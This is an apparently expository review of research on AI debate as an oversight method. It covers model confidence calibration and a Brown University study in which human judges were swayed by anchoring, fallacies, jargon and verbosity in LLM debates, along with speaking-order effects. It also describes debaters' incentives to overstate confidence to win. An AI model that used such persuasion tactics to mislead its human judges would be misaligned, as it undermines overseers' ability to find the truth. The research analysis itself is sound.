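Groups of models that answer questions with known solutions allow a more direct check of whether confidence tracks correctness. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.17 between a model's stated confidence and whether it was right before any discussion, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For two of the three models, every member of the group stated exactly the same confidence more than half the time. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was even smaller after discussion than after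 the models reviewed their own work alone.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.10 between models' confidence in the second round and whether their answers were right. Their second-round confidence was much more closely related to the confidence they had stated in the first round, with a correlation of 0.69. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than those given with 60% to 70% confidence. These models had chosen their own answers, and a debater assigned an answer to defend has even less reason to match its confidence to how likely that answer is to be right.

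Other models do respond to stated confidence. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and more confident arguments tended to persuade them more. Those arguments may also have been better, and the experiment could not separate the effect of confidence from that of quality. Even so, in 577 cases the first speaker began over 90% confident in a wrong answer, and the debate led it to the right one.

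Training might make stated confidence more informative. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a method that uses a logarithmic score to reward models for confidence that matches their accuracy. In the score's basic form, a model that assigns its answer a probability p scores ln(p) if the answer is right and ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. A model that is right half the time averages −0.69 if it always assigns 50% and −2.31 if it always assigns 99%, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its score.

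The method is for models that cooperate to find the right answer. A debater rewarded for persuading a judge has an incentive to overstate its confidence if the judge penalises hedges. Adding the logarithmic score to the reward for winning could offset this, but only on training questions whose answers the developers already know.

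## Human judges of AI debates: order, length and jargon

Much of the evidence on length and tone comes from model judges. The most direct test with people is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, in which Gefei Liu, Sonya Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University had 369 people judge debates between language models. They changed how one side argued and measured how much the verdicts changed. They also found that judges were much more accurate when the side with the right answer spoke first, but the evidence for this is limited because the debates covered only four stories and never reversed the speaking order within a story.

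### Four mysteries and 68 debates

The debates were about short detective stories with published solutions, in which a star quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase or a school trophy goes missing. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom visitors to a mystery website had found most suspicious. The judges never saw the story, so they depended on what the debaters told them.

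Each debate has six speeches. Both sides retell the case, then both make an accusation, and then each rebuts the other's. The retellings are factual but not neutral, since each debater selects facts that help its side.

The researchers generated one ordinary debate per story as a baseline. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways and left the other side's speeches unchanged.

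| Manipulation | What the rewritten side does | Does it add evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | treats one early point as the standard for judging everything else | no |
| Fallacies | relies on one of seven faulty forms of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | no |
| Jargon | restates ordinary facts in legal or forensic vocabulary | no |
| Verbosity | gives a second reason, with its own facts and explanation | yes |

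They wrote two versions of each manipulation for each side of each story, which makes 64 manipulated debates and four baselines.

The verbosity manipulation adds a new point instead of padding, so a judge who gives it some weight is not necessarily biased.

Before showing the debates to people, the researchers had six models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families judge them. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. Another model graded the quality of each side's debating, and both sides had to score at least 27 out of 30, so even the fallacious speeches had been rated excellent.

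This selection probably makes the effect on people larger than jargon or fallacies would typically produce, because it removes versions that had no effect on the models or backfired. The remaining debates may be closer to what debaters would learn to write if developers trained them against model judges.

The participants, recruited online, each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing correctly. They opened the speeches one at a time, could return to earlier ones, and gave a verdict only after the last. The researchers excluded 31 of the original 400 participants, 29 of them for reading implausibly fast. That left 72 judges of baseline debates and 297 of manipulated ones.

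### How far the manipulations moved the verdicts

Side A spoke first in every debate. Judges picked side A 67% of the time when the researchers had manipulated its speeches, and 50% of the time when they had manipulated side B's. The study's main result is half of this difference, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The full 17-point difference corresponds to the accuracy gap used earlier for answer position. In the simple judge model, the manipulation has a pull of about 0.37, somewhat less than the example judge's position bias of 0.49.

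| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side, points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect on its own, since only 72 to 76 people judged debates with each one. The estimates are too imprecise to rank, so verbosity may have influenced judges more than jargon did, or all four may have had the same effect.

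Part of the pooled shift may have been justified, because the verbose side offered more evidence. Without the verbosity estimate, the other three still average 7.8 points, with a margin of error of roughly 6.

Differences between the stories cannot explain the pooled shift either, because every manipulation appeared equally often on both sides of every story. But the confidence interval is probably somewhat too narrow. The researchers calculated it by resampling judges, and four or five people read each manipulated debate. If one version happened to be unusually persuasive, it would have swayed all its readers, and a new set of debates might not contain one like it.

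The baseline debates complicate the result because judges picked side A, which spoke first, in 71% of them, slightly more often than when its speeches were manipulated. The researchers' statistical model treats a manipulation as equally helpful to either side, so its baseline estimate falls in the middle, at 61%. With only 72 baseline judges, the observed share has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gap between 71% and 61% could be chance. Still, there is no direct sign that manipulating side A's speeches made judges more likely to pick it.

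Judges were right in about 52% of all debates and 51% of the baseline debates, hardly better than guessing. The manipulations did not lower average accuracy, because they helped the true accusation as often as the false one. The published totals imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the side accusing the culprit used a manipulation, and 43% when the side accusing the innocent rival did. Accuracy would fall if dishonest debaters used manipulations more often than honest ones.

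### Few judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about biased arguing. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported noticing some, but so did 49% of those who had read a baseline debate. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also identified the type of manipulation. Verbosity was the easiest type to recognise, and 21% of the judges who saw it named both the side and the type.

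Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side had voted for it less often than the other judges had (48% against 63%). The researchers suggest that recognising a manipulation may lead people to discount the argument. But judges were asked about manipulation after giving their verdicts, so they could also have been readier to call an argument biased because they had already rejected it. Judges who identified the manipulated side were about as accurate as the rest, reaching the right verdict 52% of the time compared with 51%.

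Confident judges were no more accurate than hesitant ones, and they were slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side. Experience with debates did not help either. Judges who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those who did not.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by contrast, confident verdicts were more reliable, possibly because its judges learned something from the debates, whereas the Brown judges stayed close to chance. If a debate does little to help people find the right answer, their confidence can only reflect how persuasive one side seemed.

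### Did speaking first help?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the actual culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the baseline debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Taken at face value, these figures imply a pull towards the first speaker of about 0.45 log-odds overall and about 0.9 in the baseline debates. That would be a strong primacy effect, whereas Engel and colleagues found a recency effect in mock jurors who, like these judges, saw the evidence piece by piece and judged at the end.

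The researchers also report that judges chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This restates the finding that side A won 67% of the debates in which it was the manipulated side and half of those in which side B was, so it is not separate evidence of an order effect.

According to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the balanced design allows position effects to be "estimated without confounding". The side accusing the culprit speaks first in two stories and second in the other two, and each manipulation appears equally often on both sides. This rules out judges favouring side A simply because it was right more often.

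Within each story, however, the first speaker, side A, always accuses the same suspect. A judge who picks side A convicts the quarterback's mother rather than the quarterback, a dinner guest named Fiona rather than a colonel, the train porter called Porter 2 rather than Porter 3, or a wrestler named Casey rather than Casey's manager, Tony. If side A's suspects looked guiltier in the debates, side A would win more often even without any effect of order.

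The table compares the stories. Its figures for human judges come from the 242 who explained their verdicts in English. The website figures show how many of the guilty votes against the two suspects went to the real culprit.

| Story | Culprit's accuser speaks | Human judges correct | Website readers' votes for the culprit | Model judges correct on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | first | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
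| Diamond necklace | first | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| School trophy | second | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |
| Missing briefcase | second | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |

Judges were most accurate on the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first. But accuracy also differed by 22 points between the trophy and briefcase stories, which had the same speaking order, so differences between stories can be as large as the reported order effect.

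The stories also offered very different clues. In the necklace story, the culprit's high heels left marks in the bedroom carpet. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who mainly cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the briefcase story, the detective suspects Porter 3 because he is aloof and wears a neat uniform, and clears Porter 2 because a master thief would not forget a passenger's name. People could easily find the case against Porter 2 more convincing, whoever spoke first.

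The last two columns provide some support for an order effect. Website readers found one story easy and one hard in each speaking order, so the stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first were not obviously easier. The model judges did worse on those stories, with 5 correct verdicts out of 12, compared with 8 out of 12 on the others.

Neither comparison is conclusive. Website readers saw the whole story, while the judges saw only the facts the debaters selected. In the trophy story, the culprit received 86% of the readers' votes but only 51% of the judges' verdicts. The models chose the second speaker in 15 of their 24 baseline verdicts, so they may have their own recency bias, as GPT-3.5 probably did in the debate.org experiment.

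The simple judge model shows why the data cannot separate the explanations. Accuracy is σ(s + b) when the culprit's accuser speaks first and σ(s − b) when it speaks second, where b is now the pull towards the first speaker. Each story has its own value of s, which can be negative if the debate points to the wrong suspect. There are four accuracies but five unknowns (four values of s and one of b), so for any value of b, including zero, some set of values for s fits the data perfectly.

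### Why more judges would not solve the problem

The researchers' test for the order effect gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats the 369 verdicts as independent, even though judges who read the same story weigh the same suspects and clues. Adding more judges would show more precisely how people respond to these four stories, but not whether speaking order or the choice of suspects caused the difference.

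If order had no effect and the researchers had chosen at random which two stories would have the culprit's accuser speak first, they would have picked the two easiest stories one time in six and the two hardest one time in six. A split this lopsided, in either direction, would therefore happen by chance a third of the time.

Treating each story as one observation gives a similar result. Average accuracy is 69% for the two stories in which the culprit's accuser goes first and 40% for the other two. The margin of error on this 29-point difference is about 49 points because there are only four observations. The baseline result has the same weakness, since its 72 judges read only four different debates.

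### What reversing the order would show

The researchers could separate the explanations by showing each story in both speaking orders. The table uses the observed accuracies to show the results expected if order has no effect and if a pull of 0.45 favors the first speaker.

| Story | Observed accuracy | Reversed order, no order effect | Reversed order, pull of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | 72% | 72% | 51% |
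| Diamond necklace | 66% | 66% | 44% |
| School trophy | 51% | 51% | 72% |
| Missing briefcase | 29% | 29% | 50% |

Unlike most sequential debates, the Brown debates are well suited to such a reversal. The researchers instructed each debater to make its accusation without answering the opponent. Each rebuttal then responds to a fixed summary of the opponent's accusation, not to the other rebuttal. The two speeches in each of the three stages could therefore swap places with little or no rewriting.

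This also means the second speaker has no real information advantage. If each side kept its label and reversing the speaking order still changed the verdicts, the judges were probably reacting to the order.

A study with 369 judges, split equally between the two orders of each story, would estimate the average effect on accuracy to within about 10 points, which is enough to detect a difference as large as the reported one in these stories. Testing whether the effect extends to other debates would require more stories, each judged in both orders.

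A first-speaker advantage is plausible here because the judge first hears about the case in the opening speech, and may already have a picture of what happened by the time the second speaker retells it. An experimenter could test this by reversing the order of only the opening speeches in some debates and only the rebuttals in others.

### Order and length in other experiments with people

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time so that neither could set the terms of the debate by going first. This also prevented a dishonest debater from building a story around the honest one's opening. In later rounds, debater A always spoke before debater B, so B had the last word before the judge's next turn. The answers were assigned at random, so this order should not have favoured the correct answer on average.

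The researchers did not report separate accuracy figures for debates where side A was correct and debates where side B was correct. Their roughly 155 debates between people would allow that comparison, with a margin of error of about 12 points. These debates covered about 54 stories, and verdicts on the same story were no more alike than verdicts on different stories, so chance differences between a few stories would affect the comparison much less than in the Brown experiment.

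The judges in that study also decided when to end the debate, which created a different kind of order effect. A quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either side could answer the other's opening. In another 8%, only about two debates, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate, so the debater who had just lost the judge's support couldn't reply. These cases resemble the vacation example, in which the winner depended on when the exchange stopped. The researchers proposed requiring another round whenever a judge changes sides.

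Each speech could have at most 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotation. In pilot debates, people did not always use the full length when limits were longer, and shorter limits sometimes left too little room for a complete argument. The equal limits prevented large differences in length, but the study did not test how length affected the verdict.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoided the Brown experiment's confound. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 scientific and technological questions, writing simultaneously, with each speech limited to 100 words. Every debate was prepared in both display orders. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after. Because this result combines the two orders, a preference for one position should not have inflated it.

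The same design could measure the preference itself. The reported percentages imply that 92 people judged debates in the main condition, so a comparison of the two orders would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Another 232 people read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. Adding them would cut the margin to about 11 points, which is still too large to rule out a moderate effect.

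Khan and colleagues did compare answer positions, and found only a small bias in people who had read a debate. If the first-speaker advantage in the Brown experiment is real, something about its format must have made order matter more, perhaps the opening retellings or the weak evidence. If the apparent advantage comes from the stories instead, the two results don't conflict.

Evidence on length is similarly limited. Khan and colleagues' trial of short and long arguments showed no sign of a large effect on human accuracy. Two earlier experiments by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested whether additional rounds help. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave judges one argument for each of two answers, which did not make them more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added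 a round of counter-arguments, but judges still performed about as well without any arguments as with them.

These results do not show that people ignore length. Both sides received the extra round, so the experiment could not reveal a preference for the side that wrote more. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also suggests that the judges may have given the debaters little attention because they could look at the passage for 90 seconds. To test people for verbosity bias, researchers would need judges who depend on the debate, and would need to pad one side's speeches in some debates and the other side's in the rest, without adding new evidence.
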